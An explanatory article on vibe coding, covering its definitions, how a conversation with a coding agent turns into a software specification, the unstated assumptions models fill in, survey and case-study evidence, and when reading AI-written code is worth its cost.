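# Vibe coding: specifying software by talking to a language model, and how reliable the result is

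## What vibe coding is and how a session runs

In vibe coding, a person tells a large language model in ordinary language what a program should do, and the model writes the code. A large language model is a system trained on huge amounts of text, including program code, that produces text in response to a request. The person judges the program mostly by running it and asks for corrections in further messages. Both professional programmers and people who have never learned a programming language work this way.

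Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former AI director at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described it as a kind of coding where you "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy spoke his requests aloud to Composer, the AI feature of the code editor Cursor, even for small changes like halving the padding on a sidebar. He accepted every change without reading the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. He copied error messages back to the model without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could easily follow. He also limited the method's scope, calling it "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, note that the post is 185 words long, whereas earlier philosophies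 of programming were introduced in whole books.

The term soon spread beyond weekend projects. Meske, Hermanns and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development*, cite the startup incubator Y Combinator, where a quarter of the companies in the Winter 2025 batch reported codebases that were 95% AI-generated. Karpathy's own use also grew more ambitious. In his December 2025 essay *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he describes vibe coding a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a language model reads, in a programming language he would otherwise have had to learn much better. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper on security checks for AI-written code, counts Anthropic's commercial product Claude Code as vibe-coded because its development lead credited Claude Code with writing all of the lead's own contributions. Neither the Y Combinator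 figure nor the lead's statement shows whether anyone read the AI-written code.

Arguments about the word are about that gap. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected that code which someone has reviewed, tested and can explain is ordinary software development, whatever wrote it. Willison reported Karpathy's reply that definitions would take some time to settle. They have not settled yet, and *Agentic Engineering* (2026) calls "vibe coding" a suitcase term, used for anything from a weekend hack to a disciplined workflow under human oversight. In an anniversary post in February 2026, which appears in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy said "agentic engineering" was his favourite name for the work that should be kept distinct from vibe coding. In *What is agentic engineering?*, an explainer for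 IBM, Gutowska (2026) defines it as using engineering expertise to direct and oversee AI agents.

### The broad sense and the strict sense

Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, tried to bring some order to this with a multivocal literature review, meaning one that covers blogs, industry reports and videos alongside academic papers. They analysed 266 sources published up to September 2026. Their definition has four features:

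- The person expresses intent mainly in natural language.
- One or more language models write the code and revise it, while the person steers with further messages.
- The person reads little or none of the generated code line by line.
- The person accepts or rejects a result mainly by how the program behaves.

In the broad sense, vibe coding requires only that a person describes what they want in natural language, a model writes the code, and the person steers it with further messages. This minimum definition leaves open how closely anyone reviews the result. The strict sense, which Karpathy described, requires all four features. An engineer at a bank who has a model write a change, reads every line of it and runs a series of checks is vibe coding only in the broad sense.

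Researchers use both definitions. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) defines vibe coding as a practice in which developers validate the code by watching what it does, without reading it line by line. Meske and colleagues instead define it by the conversation. For them, the novelty is that a machine infers what the person means, whereas traditional programming requires exact instructions. Their definition doesn't depend on how much of the code the person reads. In practice, people seem to check more than Karpathy's post suggests. Of the 157 sources that Siddeeq and colleagues used for their account of workflows, 69 report some form of systematic validation, such as automated tests.

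### Chat assistants, coding agents and app builders

AI help with programming is older than the term "vibe coding". GitHub Copilot launched in 2021 as an autocomplete tool, according to *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* in Communications of the ACM. Programmers still wrote the program themselves, and Copilot suggested code as they typed.

With a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, the person asks for a piece of code, copies the answer into the project, runs it and copies any error message back into the chat. Meske and colleagues don't call this vibe coding, because the person is still assembling a program from snippets. But a long enough chat of this kind would meet the minimum definition given by Siddeeq and colleagues.

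A coding agent makes the copying unnecessary. It is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results over many steps, so one message may set off dozens of actions. According to Ge and colleagues, an agent goes beyond plain code generation by configuring the environment a program needs, running the program, diagnosing its own errors and updating the code. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, standing instructions and checks. Claude Code is a coding agent that programmers run from a command line. Willison called its release in February 2025 the most impactful event of that year.

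An app builder such as Lovable offers the same machinery through a website, for people who want a working application and may not care about its files. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, cite Lovable's own figures of more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026.

### One turn of the loop

Siddeeq and colleagues describe a session as a loop of intent, generation, evaluation and refinement, repeated until the program does what it should. For example, the secretary of a swimming club might ask for a website where members can book lanes, try what the model generates, and then describe what needs to change.

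The secretary asks a coding agent for a page where members can see which hours are free and book a lane for an hour. That is the intent, and it leaves nearly everything open, from the colour of the buttons to where the program stores its bookings. During generation, which the secretary need not follow, the agent creates files for the page and a small database, then starts the program. It hits an error because a component is missing, so it installs the component, restarts the program and reports that the page is ready.

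To evaluate the program, the secretary opens the page and books lane 3 for six o'clock, then books it again under another name. Both bookings go through. The secretary refines the request with a second message, saying that two people can take the same lane and only the first should get it. The agent searches its files for the code that saves a booking, adds a check that the lane is still free, and restarts the program. The secretary tries the double booking again, sees that the program refuses it, and moves on to the next request.

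In the strict sense of vibe coding, the user checks nothing further. Someone who read the diff might have noticed that the program first looks up whether the lane is free and then saves the booking, so two members who press the button at the same instant can both pass the check. One person clicking in one browser will almost never cause this.

Real sessions are longer than this. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 logs of sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had opted in to sharing them. The logs hold about 229,000 user messages and two million agent actions, which comes to roughly thirteen messages per session and nine actions per message. The agent tends to begin by reading and searching files before it edits them and runs build commands. Only 12% of the messages ask for new code. A larger share, 18%, ask what some existing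 code does or how it behaves, which is not what one would expect from people who had forgotten the code exists. (The logs cover every way of using an agent, however, and not just vibe coding.)

Sarkar and Drosos studied the practice more closely but on a much smaller scale, analysing five videos, eight and a half hours in all, of programmers thinking aloud while they vibe coded. The programmers followed the same loop, but they also skimmed the generated code and occasionally edited it by hand. All of them knew how to program, so the study cannot show how the loop works for someone who can't understand the code.

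### Repositories, commits, tests and production

Research on vibe coding often uses a few terms from ordinary software work. A *repository* is the folder containing a project's files and the history of changes to them. Many are public on the website GitHub, and much of the research starts with these because anyone can inspect them. A *commit* is one recorded change in that history. It includes the diff, an author, a date and a short message, so a team can see who changed what and return to an earlier version. The club's repository might have one commit for the first booking page and another for the double-booking check.

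A *pull request* is a proposed change, consisting of one or more commits, submitted for review before it is merged into the project. On a team, this is usually when a second person reads the code. Someone working alone can skip this step and commit directly to the project, as the secretary's agent would.

A *test* is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the outcome. Functional tests check that the software does what somebody asked for, such as showing a booking after a member books a free lane. Security tests check that a particular attack fails. An attack exploits a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. Suppose each booking's web address ends in a number, and a member who changes that number can see another member's phone number. The page has a vulnerability even though every booking on it works.

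Software is in *production* when it serves real users and holds real data. The club's page goes into production on the day the secretary sends members the link, even if its code doesn't change. Deng and colleagues gathered 8,695 vibe-coded web applications from GitHub and found that 984 of them, or about 11%, were running and open to the public.

### What researchers count as vibe coding

A commit looks the same whether its author read every line or none, so researchers have to measure something else. Their measures differ, and none shows whether anyone read the code.

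Baumann and colleagues label a session "vibe coding" when the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines of code that the user committed. This was true of 41% of sessions, and the share rose over the months they observed. They also used a language model to sort users into types. Even in vibe coding sessions, the most common type, at 37%, was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects what the agent produces. Some of these users surely read the code. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in vibe coding sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where they shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues don't read much into the difference, since it could reflect better output or laxer scrutiny.

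Deng and colleagues identify vibe-coded projects by authorship in the commit history. Coding agents often mark their commits, for instance with a line in the message that names Claude as co-author. A project counts as vibe-coded if its first commit has such a mark and at least 90% of its commits and 90% of its lines come from AI. These criteria, along with some filtering for size and quality, reduced 74,800 candidate repositories to 9,041. The threshold excludes projects with much human-written logic, but it can include the work of a careful engineer who reviews everything but lets the agent do all the typing. It also misses people who commit an agent's code under their own name.

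Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) raise these same difficulties in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* and instead study 335 repositories whose creators describe them as vibe-coded. This approach probably comes closest to the strict sense, because people who choose the label are describing how they worked. But people use the label as loosely on GitHub as elsewhere, and developers who use it may differ from those who vibe code without saying so.

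*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests coding agents without a human user. The agent receives a request for a new feature in an existing project and works until it submits a solution, which is then checked with functional and security tests. Each of the 186 requests describes what the feature should do but gives no guidance on security. Nobody opens the program or sends a second message. A real user would notice some of the functional failures but might see no sign of a security flaw, so the setup probably represents strict vibe coding more accurately on security than on function.

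## How a conversation becomes a specification, and who decides what

Suppose the owner of a clinic opens a coding agent and asks for "an app where patients book appointments". The app needs many more rules than this six-word request states, because it has to do something in every situation that comes up, including ones the owner has never thought about. For example, if two patients want ten o'clock on Tuesday, the app either accepts both or turns one away.

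A *specification* states what a program must do and must never do, precisely enough to test the program against it. When people commission software traditionally, somebody usually writes part of the specification before programming starts. In vibe coding, it accumulates during the session, partly in the person's messages and partly in the code the model writes to fill in what the messages leave out.

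### Twelve decisions behind six words

In an imagined first exchange, the agent answers the request with two questions, the owner replies, and the agent builds the app. By then at least twelve decisions have been settled, but the owner made only four of them.

| Decision | Outcome in the first version | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes a booking | Patients do it themselves | The owner stated it |
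| What they book | An appointment at the clinic | The owner stated it |
| Length of an appointment | Twenty minutes | The model asked |
| Cancellations | Patients can cancel up to 24 hours ahead | The model asked |
| Double bookings | One patient at a time in the whole clinic | The model assumed it |
| Time zones | Opening hours follow UTC, the world's reference time | The model assumed it |
| Password storage | The app keeps only a hash, a scrambled form that is very hard to reverse | The model assumed it |
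| Who counts as a patient | One email address means one patient | The model assumed it |
| Who may see a booking | Anyone with an account can open any booking | Neither considered it |
| Backups | No second copy of the data exists | Neither considered it |
| A doctor falls ill | Patients with bookings hear nothing | Neither considered it |
| Old records | The app keeps them for ever | Neither considered it |

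"The model assumed it" means that the model wrote code that settles the question but never raised it with the owner. Someone reading the code could point to the lines that keep a second patient out of a taken slot. No lines deal with backups or a doctor's illness, so a reader would have to notice that they are missing. The app will still do something in those situations, even though nobody decided what. If the disk fails, for example, the clinic loses its appointments.

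An assumption can be good. Storing hashes is standard practice, and the owner would have agreed to it after a short explanation. Allowing one patient at a time would suit a clinic with one doctor, but this clinic has two. The rule about email addresses fails when a mother books for two children.

The missing rule about who may see a booking is a *hidden requirement*, something the software must satisfy that the user never stated. The owner would hardly think to state it, because no receptionist would read one patient's appointments out to another. Models are trained on descriptions of many booking systems, so a good one might well add the rule unprompted or ask about it. Another agent, or the same agent on another day, could sort the twelve decisions differently. The owner can't tell from the finished page which of the unstated ones the code handles.

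People have wanted to program in ordinary language since the early days of computing, and many earlier systems avoided this problem by limiting the input they accepted. Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) trace some of that history in *Good Vibrations?*. Some systems restricted grammar and vocabulary until each sentence had exactly one logical meaning. Others relied on examples. A FlashFill user gives a few inputs and the outputs they should produce, and the software searches for a program that fits. Pimenova and colleagues contrast these approaches with vibe coding, which involves a lot of dialogue and very little "grounding", meaning examples, tests or other material that ties the words to something a computer can check. The clinic owner can therefore ask for anything, but the model has to guess more.

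### How later messages change the specification

The owner opens the app, books ten o'clock with one doctor, and tries to book the same time with the other under a different name. The app rejects the second booking. The owner types that the clinic has two doctors, and the agent changes the code. The specification now includes a requirement that the owner had taken for granted and hadn't thought to mention.

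Other corrections express wishes that people form only after seeing the model's output. In all the videos that Sarkar and Drosos analysed, the programmers' ideas grew beyond their first plan. One programmer extending a chat application discovered only by testing it that it needed a stop button. Another removed a "completion rate" box that the model had added and noticed that a login button was missing. A third had trouble describing a matchmaking feature for a gaming website, and asked how the AI was going to "give me what I want if I don't even know".

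This also means that early guesses can steer later ones. Sarkar and Drosos call this *context momentum*, and their clearest example comes from a video outside their main sample. A user building an exchange rate application asked for historical rates without saying that they wanted a range of dates. The model supplied a date picker for a single day, which seemed good enough, so the user moved on. Later the user explicitly asked for a date range in another part of the application, but the new code still fetched a single day. The user blamed the earlier code, which is plausible, though nobody reran the session without it to check. Similarly, the clinic's agent may fix the booking page for two doctors but leave the cancellation code unchanged, so that one cancellation frees ten o'clock with both of them.

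A pasted error message changes the specification less noticeably. Suppose a patient leaves the phone number blank and the app crashes with an error about a missing value. When the owner pastes the error into the conversation, the agent could make the phone number required or allow bookings without one. Either change removes the error, but with the second the clinic can no longer ring every patient. The error shows that the code and the data don't match, but not which should change, so an owner who pastes it without comment leaves that decision to the model.

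The programmers in the videos sometimes did the same, adding little more than "Please fix it". At other times they worked out the cause first and told the model what to change. One, for example, told it to take a project's identifier from the web address. Specifying the fix keeps the decision with the person, but only someone who understands the error can do it.

People can also state requirements once for a whole project, in an instruction file that the harness passes to the model with each request. The programmer with the gaming website adapted this file from a GitHub template and listed the languages, frameworks and libraries that the site used. The clinic's file might specify that all times are Manchester times and that no patient may see another patient's data.

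Such a file helps only with decisions that somebody has thought of, though that person needn't be the owner. A template from people who have built medical software could cover several of the points that neither the owner nor the model considered. The model may also fail to follow the file. The gaming website's programmer complained that the model had ignored her instructions and needlessly exported a function (made it available to other files), and she reworded the file in response. Her session dates from spring 2025 or earlier, and today's much stronger models may well follow instructions more reliably. But an instruction file only influences what the model writes and can't detect when the program breaks a rule, as a test for that rule can.

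After fifty messages, the clinic's specification is scattered across the conversation, the instruction file and the owner's memory. Unless somebody writes it up, for instance in a formal requirement template, the code is the only complete record of what the app does, and an owner who can't read code can't look up what the agent has decided.

### Why visible choices get corrected and invisible ones do not

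The owner looks for mistakes by using the app, which catches only those that appear on screen during the session and that the owner recognises as mistakes. The problem with the two doctors showed up within minutes. The time zone mistake doesn't show up if the owner builds the app in January, when British clocks agree with UTC and every time on the screen is correct. After the clocks go forward on the last Sunday in March, patients' browsers show the nine o'clock slot as ten o'clock, so the first hour of the day is missing from the calendar and patients can book appointments for the hour after the clinic has closed.

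Some mistakes wouldn't show up even then. The owner wouldn't discover that one patient can open another's booking without two patient accounts and a reason to try it, and wouldn't notice that there was no backup until the data were gone.

The owner corrects the part of the app that they can see. After fifty rounds, the screens may be nearly flawless while the code that handles the time zone and controls access to bookings is unchanged from the first version. A polished screen is therefore poor evidence about the rest of the program, but an owner who has watched the agent fix forty things in a row may feel that there is little left to find.

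Programmers can see more of the program. Those in Sarkar and Drosos's videos opened the browser's developer tools to read error messages and watch the page's requests to the server. When they skimmed the code, they judged a diff by the size of its green and red areas and by a few familiar names, and one accepted a large batch of changes within two seconds. This seems a reasonable way to confirm that the expected code has arrived, but it is worse at finding omissions, because a missing rule doesn't appear in the diff. One programmer did suspect that another file needed changing, though the tool hadn't suggested it, but this required knowing how the parts of the project depended on each other.

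### The arithmetic of silent assumptions

The clinic's table lists four assumptions, and a real app would involve many more. Suppose there are thirty, that each is right with probability 0.98, and that they are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all thirty are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself thirty times:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

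A model that is right 98% of the time on each question therefore produces an app with at least one wrong assumption about 45% of the time. The result depends heavily on the accuracy. With 0.99 the chance of a flawless set rises to 74%, and with 0.95 it falls to 21%. To have a 95% chance of getting all thirty right, the model could afford to be wrong on only about one assumption in 585. Correction by the owner helps, but only up to a point. If half of the assumptions are visible and the owner catches every mistake among them, fifteen remain, and the chance that all of those are right is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. (Both the thirty and the 0.98 are made up for illustration.)

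The assumptions behind a real app are unlikely to be independent. If the model assumes the clinic has only one doctor, it may get the calendar, the double bookings and the cancellations all wrong. In the extreme case, an app's thirty assumptions are either all right or all wrong, so 98% of apps are flawless and the other 2% get everything wrong. At the opposite extreme, no app has more than one mistake. Since 30 × 0.02 = 0.6, 60% of apps then have one mistake and 40% are flawless. An accuracy of 98% per assumption can therefore mean that anywhere from 40% to 98% of apps are flawless, with an average of 0.6 mistakes per app in every case.

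Mistakes with a common cause probably cluster. If 0.98 were the right accuracy, clustering would put the true share above 55%, but it would also mean that the apps that do go wrong go wrong in several places at once. A single message about the second doctor might fix all of these mistakes, or it might fix the booking page and leave the others, as with the date range.

Giving every assumption the same accuracy obscures at least as much as treating them as independent. A competent model will almost certainly get password storage right, because nearly every app should handle it the same way, but it can do little more than guess how this particular clinic treats late cancellations. If twenty-nine assumptions are certain to be right and the thirtieth has a 50% chance, the average accuracy is above 98%, yet only half of the apps are flawless. Asking the owner about the thirtieth would remove the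 whole risk. A model that asks about the few facts peculiar to the clinic can therefore do more good than one that asks about everything. The calculation also ignores how much each mistake matters, counting a clumsy button label the same as an exposed list of patients.

### Who asks and who checks

Questions have a cost for the person as well. Pimenova and colleagues analysed 46 Reddit discussions and 88 LinkedIn posts about vibe coding, with more than 5,000 comments between them, and interviewed eleven practitioners in June and July 2025. Much of what these people valued was flow, the feeling of being absorbed in a task that moves along without effort. Trust in the model sustains the flow. It also governs how much people hand over, from delegating the work outright to building the program together with the model. A model that stops to ask about time zones, record keeping and sick doctors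 interrupts exactly what these people enjoy. Yet specification is also among the recurring difficulties they reported, along with debugging and the burden of reviewing code. (People who post about vibe coding are presumably keener on it than most, so the study is a better guide to what vibe coders experience than to how common each experience is.)

Concrete examples may settle such details with less effort than a long list of questions. Pimenova and colleagues cite an earlier study of people who gave a model sample inputs with the outputs they expected, and then ran the code against them. Strong examples improved the code more than programming expertise did, and worked better than having the model lead the clarification. Without knowing how to code, the clinic owner could use their knowledge of the clinic to describe a patient who cancels at nine for an appointment at ten, and say what should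 happen. That gives the agent an *acceptance criterion*, a concrete condition for judging whether a requirement has been met.

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders through the recruitment platform Prolific in February 2026 to find out how much people's habits depend on their programming experience. A third were non-developers, a third novices and a third professionals.

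The three groups hardly differed in their opinion of the code. All tended to agree that AI-generated code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly when it runs, and none was significantly more worried than the others about fragile code or hidden problems. Their behavior differed more, with non-developers more inclined to let the AI write everything with little intervention and giving it less background material. When an error occurred, they relied more on prompting again and less on debugging than professionals did. They were also the most likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers.

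Fawzy and colleagues call this a perception–action gap: people at every level know that the code may be flawed, but their ability to act on this depends on experience. The clinic owner, for example, can suspect that something is wrong without thinking to ask whether one patient can open another's booking.

However, the gap is narrower than the name suggests. The groups did not differ significantly on five of the seven statements about checking, including "I test or review AI-generated code carefully before using it". On the other two, experience accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in the ranked answers. The answers are also self-reports, and a professional may take "checking" to mean reading the code, while someone else may take it to mean clicking through the app. The groups themselves are a little imprecise, since 25 of the 96 people who had also described their experience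 four weeks earlier had put themselves in a different group then.

A further analysis controlled for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it, and how much they coded without AI. After that, the group a person belonged to no longer predicted any of the differences in checking and debugging. People who did more coding without AI checked more often and were less inclined to just prompt again. Practice in writing code may teach people to check it, or people who like to understand their code may be more likely both to write it themselves and to check it. A survey at a single point in time can't separate these explanations. Of the non-developers, 46% said they never code without AI, so they get none of that practice. One in six non-developers nevertheless used vibe coding for production tasks at work.

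### The division of work at Google DeepMind

Engineers at a leading AI laboratory differ from the clinic owner about as much as users of these tools can. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of the company's AI research and development are becoming automated while humans remain involved, and that the end-to-end process has not accelerated significantly. Across Google as a whole, AI writes 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

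The two DeepMind figures are consistent because AI can write nearly 100% of the code while people still take part in almost every change. For example, an engineer who describes a change in two sentences, rejects the first attempt and accepts the second has steered the change without writing any of it.

By the same count, about 12% of changes needed no human steering or contribution. These may be mostly routine, such as updating a component to a newer version, or some may involve real choices. The other 88% is also hard to interpret, because "steer" covers anything from a detailed design to a single remark. An engineer who steers a change may decide the one question that matters and leave thirty others to the model.

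## The case for judging software by its behaviour alone

An owner who leaves thirty decisions to a model could discover many of them by reading the code. Some experienced programmers have largely stopped reading it, and argue that for much software, reading takes more effort than it saves. In *No, I Don't Read My Code*, Haddad (2026), a data scientist, describes giving a talk with maps that Claude Code had drawn using a library called Leaflet. When someone in the audience asked what Leaflet was, Haddad didn't know and suggested, half joking, that they ask Claude Code.

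Haddad can still say exactly what each map shows, and argues that this is the knowledge that matters. A programmer needs to know what goes into a program, what should come out, what would be surprising and where the program is likely to break. Reading code was only one way to learn this, and data scientists have long sorted their data without knowing which algorithm their tools use. Now that code, tests and documentation take little effort to produce, Haddad considers the programmer's attention the only scarce resource left, to be spent on deciding what to build and whether the result does its job. When something breaks, Haddad has a test written for it so that nobody has to check it by hand again.

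How much a programmer needs to know depends on the software. Haddad thinks a prototype may require almost no knowledge, while software in production requires much more. *Read the code* (2026) quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who runs many agents at once, watches the code stream past and looks at key parts, but admits that "most code I don't read".

### Personal tools and software that would not otherwise exist

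The argument is easiest to accept when a fault can hurt only the person who built the program. Willison has a collection of 244 small vibe-coded tools. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he recommends vibe coding for such tools but calls it "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people use, because their information is at stake.

Prototypes are a similar case, since they are built to find out whether an idea works. *The AI Tarpit* (2026), a reply to Haddad, argues that programmers must mostly keep reading the code, but it makes an exception for prototypes. However, it also raises the question of when programmers who don't read the code lose control of it. A prototype can slip into production unchanged, as the swimming club's page did.

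Of the 162 vibe coders whom Fawzy and colleagues surveyed, 62% used the method for personal projects and 51% for hobbies or creative work, compared with 43% for work. Non-developers agreed more strongly than professionals that it let them build software they could not have built otherwise, with median answers of 5 and 3 on a five-point scale.

For these people, the alternative to an unread program is often a spreadsheet, a paper list or nothing, so telling them to read the code amounts to telling them to do without the program. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide by clinicians who adopted the method early, mentions their group's earlier work with colleagues who had little or no coding experience. Those colleagues showed early promise at developing health apps, "although with important caveats".

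A program can do harm, such as leaking patient records, which weakens the argument that it is better than nothing. The builder also has to keep the program working. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reviewed 101 blogs, forum posts and similar sources and found people who could build a product but couldn't debug it.

### A school-trips application built in Romanian

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes one such builder in detail. Cristina Mancas teaches primary school in Bucharest and has no background in software development. Her co-author Christian Mancas, a database academic, had previously written the applications she needed. This time she wrote a brief in Romanian and gave it to Google AI Studio, which builds applications in the browser.

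The brief was for a Microsoft Access database to manage school trips, and was far more detailed than the clinic owner's six words. Its details included a class size of 10 to 27 pupils, a rule that only pupils in a class may join its trips, and even the background colour of the menu. Her co-author added four technical instructions, including a requirement for "referential integrity", which means, for instance, that a trip can't refer to a class that doesn't exist.

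Google AI Studio built the application in about seven minutes. The interface was in excellent Romanian, the database had all the tables it needed, and the program refused duplicate pupils. Testing took the two authors more than 24 hours of work and turned up many faults, including these:

- The result was a web application that imitated Access, and they couldn't download it.
- The calendar control refused birth dates before 2013, as the brief required, but the form accepted any date typed by hand, even one in the future.
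- After a change to a pupil's birth date, the displayed age stayed the same.
- One summary of trips showed its figures under the wrong headings.
- The on-screen list of pupils who owed money included everyone enrolled on a trip.
- The program accepted a trip dated to the year 1. (The brief hadn't ruled this out.)

The paper's introduction promises to describe how the authors corrected the bugs, but the paper reports no corrections. They were still collecting faults to submit to Google AI Studio, and they left the corrected version to a later paper. So far, then, the result is an impressive first version with known faults.

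Most of these faults showed up in use, so a teacher could find them without reading any code, which supports judging software by its behaviour. But the testing took six times as long as the four hours Christian Mancas spent building an Access version for comparison (the paper doesn't say how long testing that version would take). The authors also don't report checking whether an outsider could get at the data, which would matter once the program held real children's names and birth dates.

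One application is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that "almost anybody can successfully vibe code". Its builder was a skilled user of Access with a database expert at hand, and the same two people wrote the brief and judged the result. The case shows that a non-programmer with some help can produce an application like this one while working in Romanian, but not how often others would succeed.

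### When reading the code pays

The argument about attention can be put as a rule. Let *C* be the cost of reading the code, *p* the chance that reading would catch a serious fault that would otherwise get through, and *L* the loss from that fault. Reading pays when

C < p × L

Suppose reading the code costs $400 and has a 10% chance of catching a fault. If the fault would cost $500, reading saves 0.10 × $500 = $50 on average, so it isn't worth $400. If the fault would cost $50,000, reading saves $5,000 on average and is well worth it. Reading breaks even when the fault would cost $4,000.

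The chance *p* is smaller than the chance that the code has a fault. If a fifth of such programs have a serious fault and the reader would spot half of those faults, *p* is 10%. Automatic checks lower *p* further if they catch the same faults first. People who can't read code would catch almost nothing themselves, so for them the $400 is the price of hiring somebody who can read it.

Programmers also disagree about how long it takes to read code. *Read the code* replies to Steinberger that skimming code to understand it takes hardly any time. Three Dots' *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* describes a seemingly simple feature that grew to 50,000 lines. Its author would have shipped it unread in a side project, but not in production, where an outage would cost too much. At an assumed 400 lines an hour and $100 an hour, reading all of it would cost $12,500. With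 a 10% chance of catching a serious fault, that would be worthwhile only if the fault would cause a loss of more than $125,000. The rule can therefore favour leaving even fairly important code unread if there is enough of it, which is also a reason to ask the agent for less code.

The rule depends on accurate estimates, but novices can misjudge both the chance and the size of a loss, and the two errors multiply. Suppose the clinic owner faces a 10% chance of a $50,000 loss but estimates a 1% chance of a $5,000 loss. The expected saving from reading the code then looks like $50 when it is really $5,000, and the owner skips a reading that was worth more than twelve times its price. An owner who counts only the afternoon spent rebuilding the app, and forgets the harm to patients if their records were exposed, could easily be wrong by that much.

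Some evidence suggests that people misjudge how secure their code is. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants solved two programming tasks with or without an AI assistant, knowing that the researchers would evaluate the security of their solutions. No solution was fully secure, yet most participants were confident in theirs. On one task, only three participants without the assistant and one with it acknowledged that their code was insecure. Less experienced programmers judged their code less accurately, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so overconfidence may not be confined to novices.

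### Production use within limits

Erik Schluntz, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the May 2025 talk *Vibe coding in prod* that even production code can go largely unread under the right conditions. Schluntz reasons that an engineer can review an hour's worth of an agent's work at a time, but not a week's worth, so people who insist on reading every line will eventually become the bottleneck. Schluntz proposes to "forget that the code exists, but not that the product exists".

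The main example is a change of 22,000 lines, written largely by Claude, to the production code that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. People spent days working out the requirements and guiding the model. They concentrated the change in what Schluntz calls leaf nodes, parts of the program that nothing else depends on, and a human reviewed the parts that others would later build on. The team designed the system so that people could easily check its inputs and outputs, and ran long stress tests because stability was their biggest worry. Schluntz says they were as confident in this change as in any other, and that it saved about a week of human time.

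Under the break-even rule, outside checks make reading the code less likely to catch anything new, and keeping to leaf nodes limits the loss. Schluntz concedes the objection that nobody can measure technical debt, the future work created by code that is hard to change, without reading the code. This debt matters less in leaf nodes, because nothing depends on them and they are unlikely to change.

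But a leaf node can still do a lot of harm. A page that prints the clinic's patient list may have nothing built on top of it and still show the list to a stranger. When someone in the audience asked about security, Schluntz said that the system in the example ran entirely offline. Most web applications can't rely on that, and Deng and colleagues audited the security of deployed vibe-coded applications. Schluntz also said that vibe coding in production isn't for everybody, because people with no technical background don't know which questions to ask.

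The talk is good evidence that a skilled team can work this way, but much weaker evidence about how reliable the result is, because it describes only one success, the speaker works for the company that sells the model, and it gives no figures on faults found later.

### How far the comparison with compilers goes

Schluntz's favourite analogy is with compilers, programs that translate code in a language such as C into instructions that a processor can run. He supposes that early programmers distrusted compilers and read their output. That became impractical as programs grew, and today few programmers read the output. Perhaps programmers will also mostly stop reading code written by a model.

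*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by an engineer at the software security company Trail of Bits, rejects the analogy between language models and compilers. The C language defines what an addition means. A compiler can carry it out in different ways, but if it changes the result, it has a bug. "Fix the authentication bug" has no such definition, so a model has to infer which login system the person means and what would count as fixed.

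Even a request that looks exact can leave something for the model to infer. The engineer asked three leading models to translate a C function into Python. The function adds one to a whole number, and all three models gave the obvious translation. But a C integer has a maximum size, and C doesn't define what happens when a program exceeds it, whereas Python produces a larger number. The right translation depends on what the original programmer was relying on, which the function doesn't record. A stronger model than those of December 2025 might notice the problem, but it would still need the user to supply that information.

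Trail of Bits puts much of the blame on randomness, since the same request can produce different code each time. Ambiguity in the request seems a bigger problem. Many different apps would fit the clinic owner's request, and a model that produced the same one every time might still produce one built for a clinic with a single doctor.

Eline (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that compilers have bugs too, but that engineers can find the fault in a compiler's source code, repair it and add a test that shows if it returns. Nobody can do this with the numbers inside a language model. The program the model wrote is still ordinary code, so the clinic's app can be repaired and tested like any other, but the same model may make the same mistake in the next clinic's app.

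*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) shows what it would take for the analogy to hold. In this experimental language, the programmer writes only a formal specification. The model writes the code, along with proofs that the code satisfies the specification and that the specification allows exactly one output for every valid input. A separate program checks the proofs. To specify the largest number in a list, for example, the programmer writes that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. For the list 3, 7, 5, only 7 meets both conditions. Without the first condition, 8 or 100 would also qualify, and the system would reject the specification as ambiguous.

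If formal rules leave the model nothing to decide about the output, the programmer almost never needs to read the code. The model still affects how fast the program runs, and a bug in the proof checker could cause it to accept an incorrect program. But the programmer must state every rule formally, which Henniger and colleagues themselves regard as essentially programming. Vibe coding is attractive largely because it spares people that work.

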